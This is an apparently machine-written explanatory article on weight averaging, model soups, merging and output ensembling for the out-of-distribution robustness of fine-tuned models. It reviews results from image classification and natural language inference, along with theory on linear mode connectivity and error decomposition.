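# Weight averaging and ensembling for the out-of-distribution robustness of fine-tuned language models

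## What do weight averaging, ensembling and out-of-distribution robustness mean?

Weight averaging and ensembling are two ways of combining several trained neural networks. Weight averaging takes the mean of the networks' internal numbers, called weights, to make one new network. Ensembling runs each network on the same input and combines their answers. Engineers use both to raise accuracy, and sometimes to help a model stay accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data from a different source than the model's training data. Test data from the same source is in-distribution (ID).

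Natural language inference is a good example of the problem. The task is to judge whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of 570,000 such pairs with photo captions as premises. One caption describes a soccer game with several men playing, which entails that some men are playing a sport. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) then introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way from ten genres of English. It includes government reports, speeches, letters and press releases. In one government example, the premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and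 the hypothesis is that the money did not solve the problem, which may or may not be true (neutral). Government premises average 24.4 words and captions average 14.1, and captions rarely refer to time, belief or obligation.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a change lowers accuracy. They trained RoBERTa-base, a text model from 2019, on the captions. It labelled 90.80% of unseen caption pairs correctly, but only 77.31% of pairs from a five-genre MultiNLI test set that includes the government text, even though the task and the three labels were the same. Averaging and ensembling might reduce this 13.5-point drop.

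RoBERTa-base is a base model, which means its developers had already trained it on a large body of unlabelled text. Talman and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on labelled pairs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment during training. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas adapter methods freeze the base model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common adapter for large language models, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Two fine-tuning runs from the same base model produce different weights if they use different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step) or if the data arrives in a different random order. Anyone who tunes a model therefore tends to end up with several slightly different versions of it.

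### Six operations and what they cost

The base model has weights θ₀, the k checkpoints or fine-tuned models have weights θ₁ to θₖ, and f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x. An inference pass is one run of a network on one input.

| Operation | Output | Training runs | Inference passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint averaging | f(x; (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k), all from one run | 1 | 1 |
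| Uniform soup | f(x; (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k), from separate runs on one task | k | 1 |
| Greedy soup | f(x; mean of the selected θᵢ) | k | 1 |
| Base interpolation | f(x; (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁), with α between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merging | f(x; θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θₖ − θ₀)]), from different datasets | k | 1 |
| Output ensemble | (f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θₖ))/k | usually k | k |

The simplest form of checkpoint averaging saves the weights at equal intervals and takes their plain mean. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, keeps the learning rate high or cycles it so that training continues to explore different weights. When SWA adds a new checkpoint w to the mean w̄ of n earlier checkpoints, the mean becomes (n·w̄ + w)/(n + 1). This requires storing one extra copy of the weights.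 Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested two rolling variants on seven training tasks, from translation to medical imaging. The averaged models reached a target score in 78% of the usual steps on average, but their final scores improved only slightly. These scores come from each task's own held-out data, so they don't measure OOD robustness.

A model soup averages separate runs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, compared the uniform soup, which takes in every model, with a greedy version that guards against bad ingredients:

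1. Fine-tune k models from one base, and measure each on a validation set: held-out ID data that serves for choosing between models.
2. Sort them by validation accuracy and put the best one in the soup.
3. Take the next model on the list, average its weights with those of the models already in the soup, and measure the result on the validation set.
4. Keep the newcomer if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise throw it out.
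5. Go on to the end of the list. The mean of the models that remain is the greedy soup.

The greedy soup procedure starts from the best model and never accepts a drop in validation performance, so the soup cannot do worse than that model on the validation set. This guarantee does not extend to OOD data. Practitioners have often already done the k runs, since they try many hyperparameters anyway and keep only the best model. The greedy soup then adds only some validation checks.

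Base interpolation averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the base model it started from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) proposed it for image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, under the name WiSE-FT. At α = 0 the result is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. Their base models could classify images before fine-tuning, but a base model like RoBERTa has no trained output layer for natural-language-inference labels, so the model at α = 0 is much less useful.

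Merging, as distinct from souping, combines models fine-tuned on different datasets, domains or tasks. Song and Zheng (2026) use the word more broadly, for weight combination in general, in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The building block is the task vector, θᵢ − θ₀, which is the change that fine-tuning made to the base. Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, scales the sum by λ and adds it back to the base, as in the table. With λ = 1/k, the result is the mean of the models, and with a single task vector, it is base interpolation.

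*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) also describes two refinements that deal with noise and conflict between task vectors. TIES sets the small entries of each vector to zero, picks for each weight the sign with the larger total magnitude, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE sets entries to zero at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which preserves their expected value. A common version of DARE then applies TIES.

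All of these methods need models of identical shape and, in practice, a common base. An output ensemble needs neither. It can combine unrelated networks as long as their outputs are comparable, for example because they share a label set. However, it uses more compute at inference, since k models need k passes for every input. Training can take less compute than the table suggests, because checkpoints from a single run can also form an ensemble, but inference still takes k passes.

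### Why the two kinds of average disagree

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs f(x) = a·b·x. It answers "yes" (entailment) when the output exceeds 3.5 and "no" otherwise. One model has a = 1 and b = 3, and another has a = 3 and b = 1. For the input x = 1, both models output 3 and answer "no". Their output ensemble takes the mean of the two outputs, which is also 3, so it answers "no" too. Averaging the weights instead gives a = 2 and b = 2, so the output is 4 and the answer is "yes".

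Averaging can give worse results. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) define the same function, with output 4 at x = 1, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input.

For any two such models at x = 1, the weight-averaged output minus the mean output equals −(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4. Halving both differences reduces this gap to a quarter of its size. Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models that stay close to a common base can therefore produce a single model that behaves much like their ensemble, although real networks have many layers and closeness alone does not guarantee this. For the same reason, averaging the two thin matrices of LoRA adapters separately is not the same as averaging their products.

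Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging raw outputs when the output is linear in the weights. Wortsman and colleagues point out, for base interpolation, that this holds when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.

### Five things called "out-of-distribution"

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 papers on how language models generalise and found no agreed standard for testing generalisation. Its taxonomy distinguishes several types, including generalisation across domains, languages and tasks, and robustness to misleading patterns in the training data. Work on large language models has added the retention of older abilities to this list. A method can improve one of these without improving another.

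**A new domain.** The task stays fixed while the source, genre or topic changes, for example from captions to government reports. Hupkes and colleagues concede that "domain" has no precise definition. A domain change is the only one of the five with a close counterpart in the image literature on domain generalization, where a classifier trained on photographs must recognise the same objects in sketches. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), a survey, uses "domain generalization" differently, to mean building one system that handles several known targets, and calls the harder case of unknown targets "out-of-domain generalization".

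**A challenge set** is a test designed to make a model that relies on a known shortcut give wrong answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support that rule and only 261 contradict it. Their test set, HANS, uses templates to generate pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the rule fails. The sentences are short and plain, and their verbs are common in the training data, but the shortcut works less often.

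**A new language.** *Free Lunch* (Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš, 2023) fine-tuned a multilingual model on English examples and tested it on other languages, including 37 for natural language inference. The test language can differ from English in script, vocabulary and word order all at once. But the base model was usually pretrained on unlabelled text in that language, so it is new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

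A **held-out task** is a kind of task the model wasn't fine-tuned on. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned models on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, merged them, and tested the result on four other kinds, including inference and working out what a pronoun refers to. Even the set of possible answers differs from the one in fine-tuning, so the test only makes sense for models that take instructions as text and answer in text.

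**Retention of general abilities.** *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics and used "OOD" for the average score on seven general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the mathematics score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by 16.00 points and lowered its general score by 2.83. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised the mathematics score by 14.07 points without lowering the general score. These changes are measured from the base model's own score, so a negative change means forgetting. A domain-shift study instead compares one fine-tuned model's scores on two datasets.

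All five test sets are fixed beforehand and identical for every model, so none is a worst-case attack, in which an adversary studies a particular model and searches for the input that breaks it. HANS comes closest because its designers targeted a weakness, but it was one they hypothesized in inference models in general. A gain on any of these tests is therefore not evidence of resistance to deliberate manipulation. "Out-of-distribution" describes distance from the fine-tuning data. The pre-training data of a large language model is often secret and may well contain similar text, so out-of-distribution inputs are not necessarily new to the model.

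### Better than what?

A model may have higher OOD accuracy just because it is better overall, since accuracy on shifted data tends to rise with accuracy on ID data. For image classifiers, Wortsman and colleagues therefore also report effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from the model's ID accuracy. A method that raises both accuracies along the usual trend is useful, but its effective robustness is zero.

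The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Suppose five fine-tuned models score 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 on OOD data, and a soup of all five scores 76. The soup is two points above the average of the five models but two points below the best one. If the baseline is instead the model selected by ID validation, and that happens to be the one that scores 72, the soup is four points above it.

Such spreads occur in practice. In one of the image experiments in *Model soups*, the two best models by ImageNet accuracy scored 80.38% and 79.89%, a difference of half a point. On shifted test sets they scored 47.83% and 43.87%, so the choice between them mattered much more under shift than on ID data. In another, larger experiment, the model picked on ID validation data averaged 84.38% under shift and the greedy soup averaged 85.02%. Wortsman and colleagues also gave the single models an unfair advantage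 by picking the one with the highest average on the shifted test sets themselves. That model averaged 84.68%, which reduced the soup's lead from 0.64 points to 0.34.

The compute a method uses is a reasonable guide to choosing its baseline. Talman and colleagues compare SWA with the mean of five ordinary runs, which is fair because SWA needs only one run and the mean estimates how well one run performs. That baseline is too weak for a soup of five models, which should be compared with whichever of the five has the best ID validation score, since selecting that model requires no extra training. An ensemble of five also uses five times as much compute at inference as one model, and that compute could have gone into a larger single model.

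Picking the model that does best on OOD data requires labelled examples from the source that is supposed to be unknown. Schmidt and colleagues object that cross-lingual studies frequently evaluate the checkpoint that does best on validation data in the target language, even though "zero-shot" transfer assumes that no labelled examples in that language are available. They report three single-run baselines: the last checkpoint, the best on English validation data and the best on target-language data. Only the first two can be chosen without labels in the target language, and they treat the third as an upper bound.

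## What did averaging achieve in image classification?

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, and their results are the main reason to expect gains in language. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the web with their captions. It can classify an image without fine-tuning by choosing the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon". The runs used random settings for the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation.

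Five other test sets measure performance under distribution shift. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50, an older network, misclassified, which makes it the closest of the five to a challenge set. All scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

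| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Mean of five shifted sets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup, which kept only five of the 72 models, beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 points under shift. Part of the difference arises because the best model got about half its answers wrong under shift, which left more room to improve. The soup removed 3.3% of that model's errors on ImageNet and 5.6% under shift, so the gain is still larger under shift, but less dramatically. The gain also depends on which model happened to rank first, since the soup would have led the runner-up by almost seven points under shift.

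The uniform soup is better evidence that averaging helps specifically on shifted data. It scored 0.41 points lower than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.62 points higher on the shifted test sets. A general improvement would have raised ImageNet accuracy too, so it cannot explain this result. The uniform soup has higher effective robustness than the best single model.

Ensembles do better on ImageNet, while soups do better under distribution shift. With all 72 models, the ensemble leads by 1.22 points on ImageNet and the soup leads by 0.68 under shift. With greedy selection, the ensemble leads by 0.87 on ImageNet and the soup by 1.31 under shift. Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined random pairs of models. In a test with 20 models that differed only in their random seed, ensembling also improved calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how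 often it is right), but souping did not.

Both greedy versions beat their plain counterparts on ImageNet but do worse under distribution shift, presumably because the models are selected using only ImageNet data. But Wortsman and colleagues found that a uniform soup, which includes every model, beat the best single model on ImageNet only when all of those models were accurate, as with 12 fine-tuned copies of ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP.

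### Larger models and narrower pre-training

The gains shrink for stronger models. Google trained ViT-G, a large image model, on a private collection of about three billion images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 58 times, and the greedy soup averaged 14 of the resulting models. The soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and accuracy under shift by 0.64 points. The greedy ensemble nearly matched the soup on ImageNet, at 90.93%, but under shift it scored 84.33%, no better than the single model.

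Results were similar for twenty fine-tuned copies of BASIC-L, another model that learned from images and captions. The greedy soup gained 0.15 points on ImageNet and 0.77 under shift. The ensemble scored 0.04 points higher than the soup on ImageNet and 0.20 lower under shift. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as those for CLIP.

The gain from averaging also depends on the base model. When Wortsman and colleagues repeated the CLIP search with a model pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied collection, the greedy soup still helped on ImageNet, but less. In a separate test with five runs that differed only in their seed, CLIP benefited more than the ImageNet-22k model from both souping and ensembling. Broad pre-training seems to make fine-tuned models easier to combine, but it does not guarantee a large gain when accuracy is already above 90%, as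 with ViT-G. The paper's small test on text classifiers also gave weaker gains than its image experiments.

### Halfway back to the base

Base interpolation produced a much larger improvement with a single training run. In the WiSE-FT experiments, Wortsman and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP on ImageNet and the same five shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Mean of five shifted sets (OOD) |
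|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Midpoint of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted datasets. An equal average of the base and fine-tuned weights kept the whole ImageNet gain. On the shifted datasets, it scored 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model and 3.5 points above the base model.

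The result does not depend on careful tuning of α. Choosing the best value on the shifted test sets would have raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.4%. The midpoint also beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points on six further shifts, and never reduced ID accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

Two of those six cases, satellite images and wildlife photographs, are especially relevant to language. The untuned CLIP model scored below 30% on both under shift, yet the midpoint improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. A base model can therefore be bad at a task and still be useful for interpolation. But CLIP, unlike RoBERTa, had a working classifier before fine-tuning.

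The two kinds of averaging can also be combined. In *Model soups*, moving a soup's weights partway back to the base model's further raised its accuracy under distribution shift. The soups balanced ID and OOD accuracy better than interpolating any single fine-tuned model with the base did.

### Several training domains, one left out

A second line of work trains models on several domains at once and uses a common benchmark, DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, and its score is its accuracy on the hidden domain. Each domain is hidden in turn. The standard way to choose settings uses only held-out data from the training domains.

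In the PACS dataset, for example, a model might learn to recognise dogs and horses in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and found that careful ordinary training worked as well as eight algorithms designed for this problem. That made the later gains from averaging notable, since averaging needs no special training objective.

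Three papers then reported results averaged over five DomainBed datasets, all with ResNet-50 as the base. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) averaged the weights from every training step after validation loss stopped falling and before it clearly rose. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept a running mean of the weights in each of six runs, then combined the outputs of the six averaged models. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (DiWA), Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) averaged weights from up to 60 runs.

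| Method | Ordinary training in the same paper | With the method | Inference passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD, one run | 64.2 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Running mean, one run | 64.0 | 66.5 | 1 |
| Output ensemble, six runs | 64.0 | 66.8 | 6 |
| Ensemble of Averages, six runs | 64.0 | 68.0 | 6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 65.6 | 68.0 | 1 |

The papers use different baselines, so gains within a paper are more informative than final scores. Cha and colleagues report a 3.6-point gain for SWAD over an earlier published baseline of 63.3%. Their own rerun of ordinary training reached 64.2%, mostly because they trained for longer on the largest dataset, so SWAD's gain over that rerun is 2.7 points.

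Averaging weights within a single run gives much of the benefit. In the DiWA experiments, a running mean over one run scored 67.1%, and averaging 60 runs instead added only 0.9 points. Arpit and colleagues found that one averaged run nearly equalled an ensemble of six ordinary runs. An ensemble of averaged models beat both, so combining weight averaging with ensembling helped further.

DomainBed gives less support to the idea that soups beat ensembles under shift, because the two look tied there. With 20 runs each, DiWA scored 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2% when all runs started from the same trained classifier layer. When that layer started from random values, DiWA scored 66.8% and the ensemble 67.1%.

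Arpit and colleagues confirmed that pre-training matters. Their full method gained 4 points with a base model pre-trained only on ImageNet, 5 points with one of similar size also pre-trained on a billion Instagram images, and 6 points with a larger one pre-trained on 3.6 billion images. The last model had both a larger network and more data, so the extra point could have come from either.

Averaging improved accuracy both with and without distribution shift, and the gain was not always larger under shift. On ImageNet, SWAD followed the same pattern as the soups, gaining 0.5 points on the original test set and 2.1 on ImageNet-R. On PACS, it gained 1.8 points on hidden domains and 1.1 on familiar ones, but this removed only 12% of the errors on hidden domains, compared with 32% on familiar ones. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, the running mean gained 4.0 points on hidden domains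 and 6.5 in a separate ID experiment that trained on all the domains.

Averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint from a training run. Arpit and colleagues ranked each run's checkpoints by ID validation accuracy and measured how well that ranking matched the ranking by accuracy on a hidden domain. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary checkpoints and between 0.52 and 0.90 for averaged ones, where 1 is a perfect match. However, ID accuracy remained a poor guide for choosing between separately trained models.

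Weight averaging had one clear failure, on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but the relationship reverses at test time. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging did not help there. All the models learn the same misleading rule, so combining them leaves it in place. This is the closest image counterpart to language challenge sets such as HANS.

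### What newer tests have changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports these results but suggests that simple soups are less dependable. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports "mixed results" from averaging fine-tuned models that differ in a single hyperparameter. In *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues used a method called Model Stock to merge all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP models from the original soup experiment. Many of the merged models did worse than the better member of the pair, both on ImageNet and under shift.

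The most direct retest is by Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*. They tested two publicly available CLIP models, both fine-tuned on ImageNet, and their soup on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The base model, without fine-tuning, had a mean accuracy of 47.24% on these sets. The better fine-tuned model reached 41.86% and the soup 43.58%, so the soup recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

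Model Stock did better on the same pair of models. It averages them and then moves each layer back toward the base model, moving it further where the two fine-tuning runs disagree more. It scored 48.85% under distribution shift and 79.67% on ImageNet, the highest ImageNet score in the comparison, while the soup scored 78.97% on ImageNet. Buades and Lisani raised the average score on the shifted datasets to about 52% with their own search, but that search used labelled examples from one of those datasets.

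Comparing a soup only with fine-tuned models can therefore make it look more robust than it is, so the comparison should also include the untuned base model whenever that model can do the task. Both 2026 tests used the same small version of CLIP as the 72-model experiment, so they don't show how soups of newer and larger image models behave.

### Regularities to test on language models

The image results suggest seven regularities that experiments on text could confirm or contradict:

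1. Averaging gains more points on OOD data than on ID data, relative to the model with the best ID validation score. The ImageNet results support this more consistently than DomainBed does.
2. A soup roughly matches or beats an output ensemble of the same models on OOD data, and loses to it on ID data.
3. A uniform soup can fall below the best single model on ID data if some of its ingredients are weak, and greedy selection prevents this.
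4. Checkpoint averaging within one run delivers more than half of the OOD gain available from averaging many runs.
5. Interpolating halfway back to a base that can already attempt the task raises OOD accuracy at little or no cost in ID accuracy.
6. Broader pre-training makes the gains larger, as long as the model still has room to improve.
7. Averaging does not help when all the models have learned the same shortcut and the test data reverses it.

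## Why can averaged weights work, and when do they fail?

The average of two good networks need not be good, as the toy network with weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) showed. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually avoid this problem. A theory has to explain why their average works and why it often outperforms the individual models.

### The straight line between two models

Suppose two models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, and L is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between the models exceeds the weighted average of their own losses:

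B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

If both models have a loss of 0.30 and the loss peaks at 0.50 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.20. Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier is about zero. The barrier cannot be negative, because the expression in braces is zero at both ends. The barrier is therefore zero both when the loss stays level between the models and when it dips in the middle, so a zero barrier does not show whether averaging brings a gain.

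*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) uses this weighted form. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) instead subtracts the plain mean of the two losses, which is suitable only when they are nearly equal. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss changes linearly from one to the other, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.2, while the weighted form gives zero.

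Differences in neuron order are one source of barriers. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two networks trained from different random weights can learn the same features in different positions, and averaging them then mixes unrelated features. Crisostomi explains that models fine-tuned from the same base are easier to average partly because pre-training largely fixes the order. Independently trained transformers need an extra alignment step, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) develop.

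Averaging can fail even when two networks start from the same random weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from identical weights but with the data in a different order. On ImageNet, models with weights partway between those of the two copies did no better than chance. When the copies also shared an early part of their training, averaging them no longer reduced accuracy.

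Fine-tuning resembles that second case, with pre-training as the shared part. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between two models trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned pair ended 178 units apart in weight space and the pair trained from random weights ended 822 apart. On chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, so distance is only a rough guide to whether a barrier exists. Song and Zheng note, however, that theoretical guarantees for merged models become tighter as the distance shrinks.

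Models fine-tuned from the same base can still have loss barriers between them. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice and measured the loss on the plane through the base and the two resulting models. At moderate learning rates, the loss was bowl-shaped on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets, and the best point on the plane was not any of the three models. When one run used a learning rate ten times higher, error rose between the two fine-tuned models. Juneja and colleagues found barriers even between BERT text classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They also found planes through three classifiers where the loss was higher in the middle than along the edges, so checking models in pairs does not guarantee that a larger soup will work.

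In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that longer training also raises the barrier. They trained each LoRA adapter on one of five domains, such as mathematics or code, using Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They continued training for five times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss. The barrier between pairs of adapters grew throughout but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps the models close together by limiting how the weights can change, but they did not compare it with full fine-tuning.

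Even so, the plain average of the five adapters had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy by the end of training, so a moderate barrier doesn't guarantee a good average, at least for models that learned different tasks. TIES, which removes small and conflicting changes before averaging, did best with adapters trained well past the validation optimum.

### Which errors cancel

The absence of a barrier explains why averaging does little harm. To explain the gains, Ramé and colleagues start from the fact that a weight average approximates an output ensemble when the models are close together. They then split the expected error of an average of M models into four terms:

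expected error = bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + O(Δ²)

Imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times and taking the mean prediction for each input.

- **Bias** is the difference between the correct answer and that mean prediction.
- **Variance** is the average squared distance of a single run's prediction from the mean.
- **Covariance** is the average product of two runs' deviations from the mean, and is high when the runs tend to be wrong in the same direction.
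- **Δ** is the largest distance in weight space between any of the M models and their average. The notation O(Δ²) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the square of that distance.

The bias, variance and covariance terms add up to the error of an output ensemble, and the remainder comes from averaging weights instead of outputs. Squaring the mean of M deviations gives M² products, each divided by M². M of these products multiply a deviation by itself, so the variance term has a factor of 1/M. The other M(M − 1) multiply the deviations of two different models, so the covariance term has a factor of (M − 1)/M.

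If ten models each have a variance of 0.04 and the covariance between them is 0.01, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.004 + 0.009 = 0.013, about a third of a single model's variance. If the covariance is 0.035, they add up to 0.004 + 0.0315 = 0.0355, so averaging removes only 11% of the variance. Adding more models would hardly help, because errors that all the models share do not average out, and the sum can never fall below the covariance.

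By the same formula, ignoring the remainder, the gain over a typical single model is (M − 1)/M × (variance − covariance), which is 0.027 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second. Variance minus covariance equals half the average squared difference between two models' predictions, so engineers can estimate the possible gain on a new domain without labels by measuring how much the models disagree there. This estimate holds for squared error, but only roughly for accuracy.

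Fine-tuning from a shared base keeps models close enough for their weights to be averaged, but it also makes their errors more alike. Neyshabur and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same weights make more similar mistakes than models trained from scratch. To reduce this similarity, Ramé and colleagues varied the hyperparameters and data order between runs. On OfficeHome, models from separate runs disagreed more than checkpoints from a single run, and averages of more diverse models outperformed their individual members by more.

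The average could be worse than the models in it if the runs used extreme hyperparameters or started with different values in the classifier layer. Different starting values matter for text classifiers built on RoBERTa because their classifier layer is new. The runs should all start from the same copy of that layer, even if its values are random.

The decomposition also suggests that averaging can help when the inputs look different but the correct labelling rule stays the same. Training constrains the predictions less on such inputs, so separate runs disagree more, which raises the variance that averaging can reduce. When the relationship between inputs and labels changes, bias rises, and averaging does not reduce bias. Ramé and colleagues use this to explain why averaging failed on the ColoredMNIST digits.

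By the same reasoning, averaging should help more when a natural language inference model moves from captions to government reports than on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut fails. But a real change of domain can involve both a new kind of text and a failed shortcut. Inputs unlike anything in the training data can also raise bias, which better pre-training may reduce but averaging cannot.

Ramé and colleagues prove the decomposition only for squared error and for runs drawn from the same distribution of settings. Their link between unfamiliar inputs and variance also assumes very wide networks and training examples that barely affect one another. Kozodoi and colleagues applied the decomposition to their adapters and found that bias fell with longer training while variance and covariance rose. But each adapter learned a different domain, so the runs did not come from one distribution and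 the decomposition applies only by analogy.

An older explanation is that averaging finds flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If the test data shifts the loss surface slightly, a model in a flat region should lose less accuracy than one in a narrow valley. Cha and colleagues designed SWAD on this basis. The main objection, from Ramé and colleagues, is that flatness does not control how far the test data differs from the training data, and that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions, does worse than weight averaging on OOD data. CLIP experiments by Wortsman and colleagues support this objection. SAM raised ImageNet accuracy from about 79.2% to 79.6% but lowered accuracy under shift from 45.1% to 43.8%. A soup of two SAM models scored 44.4% under shift, against 46.5% for a soup of two ordinary ones. Flatness may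 contribute to the gains from averaging, but it does not fully explain them.

### When does a soup beat an ensemble?

The remainder in the decomposition can have either sign, so a soup can do better or worse than an ensemble of the same models. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference when there are two models, with weight 1 − α on one and α on the other:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ [α(1 − α)/2] × (−C + β²V)

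A negative result means the soup is better. C is the curvature of the soup's loss as α changes. It is positive where the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) along the line, which favours the soup.

V measures how much the two models disagree. For each input, their raw scores differ by some amount on each label. V is the variance of these differences, weighted by the probability the soup gives each label and averaged over all inputs. It can't be negative, so this term always favours the ensemble. V is small if the models are similar or if the soup is confident. The factor β rescales the raw scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

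Suppose there are two labels, and the second model's raw score is one point higher than the first model's for "yes" and one point lower for "no". Let β = 1 and C = 0.6, and take the midpoint, where α(1 − α)/2 is 1/8. If the soup gives each label a probability of 50%, V is 1 and the difference is (−0.6 + 1)/8 = 0.05, so the ensemble has the lower loss. If the soup gives one label 99%, V is about 0.04 and the difference is −0.07, so the soup has the lower loss.

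The soup therefore outperforms the ensemble only if the curvature of the loss exceeds β²V, so convexity alone is not enough. When the raw scores are linear in the weights, the curvature equals β²V exactly and the difference is zero, as expected.

The derivation assumes that the soup's raw scores are close to the ensemble's, and that the scores follow a roughly quadratic, nearly straight curve between the two models. These assumptions are plausible for models that stay close together and doubtful for models that are far apart.

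Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP models, using ImageNet and the five shifted test sets. At learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the predicted differences correlated strongly with the real ones and usually had the right sign. The team did not expect the approximation to be accurate at 10⁻⁴, where fine-tuned models end up far from the base and the greedy soup often rejects them. Without the rescaling (β fixed at 1), the approximation was much worse at predicting differences in error rate.

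The formula is more useful for explaining results than for choosing a method, because computing C requires labelled test data, which could be used to compare the soup and the ensemble directly. The formula also does not predict that soups will beat ensembles under distribution shift, as they did on the ImageNet variants. Models often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which by itself would favour the ensemble.

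### Should the updates agree or differ?

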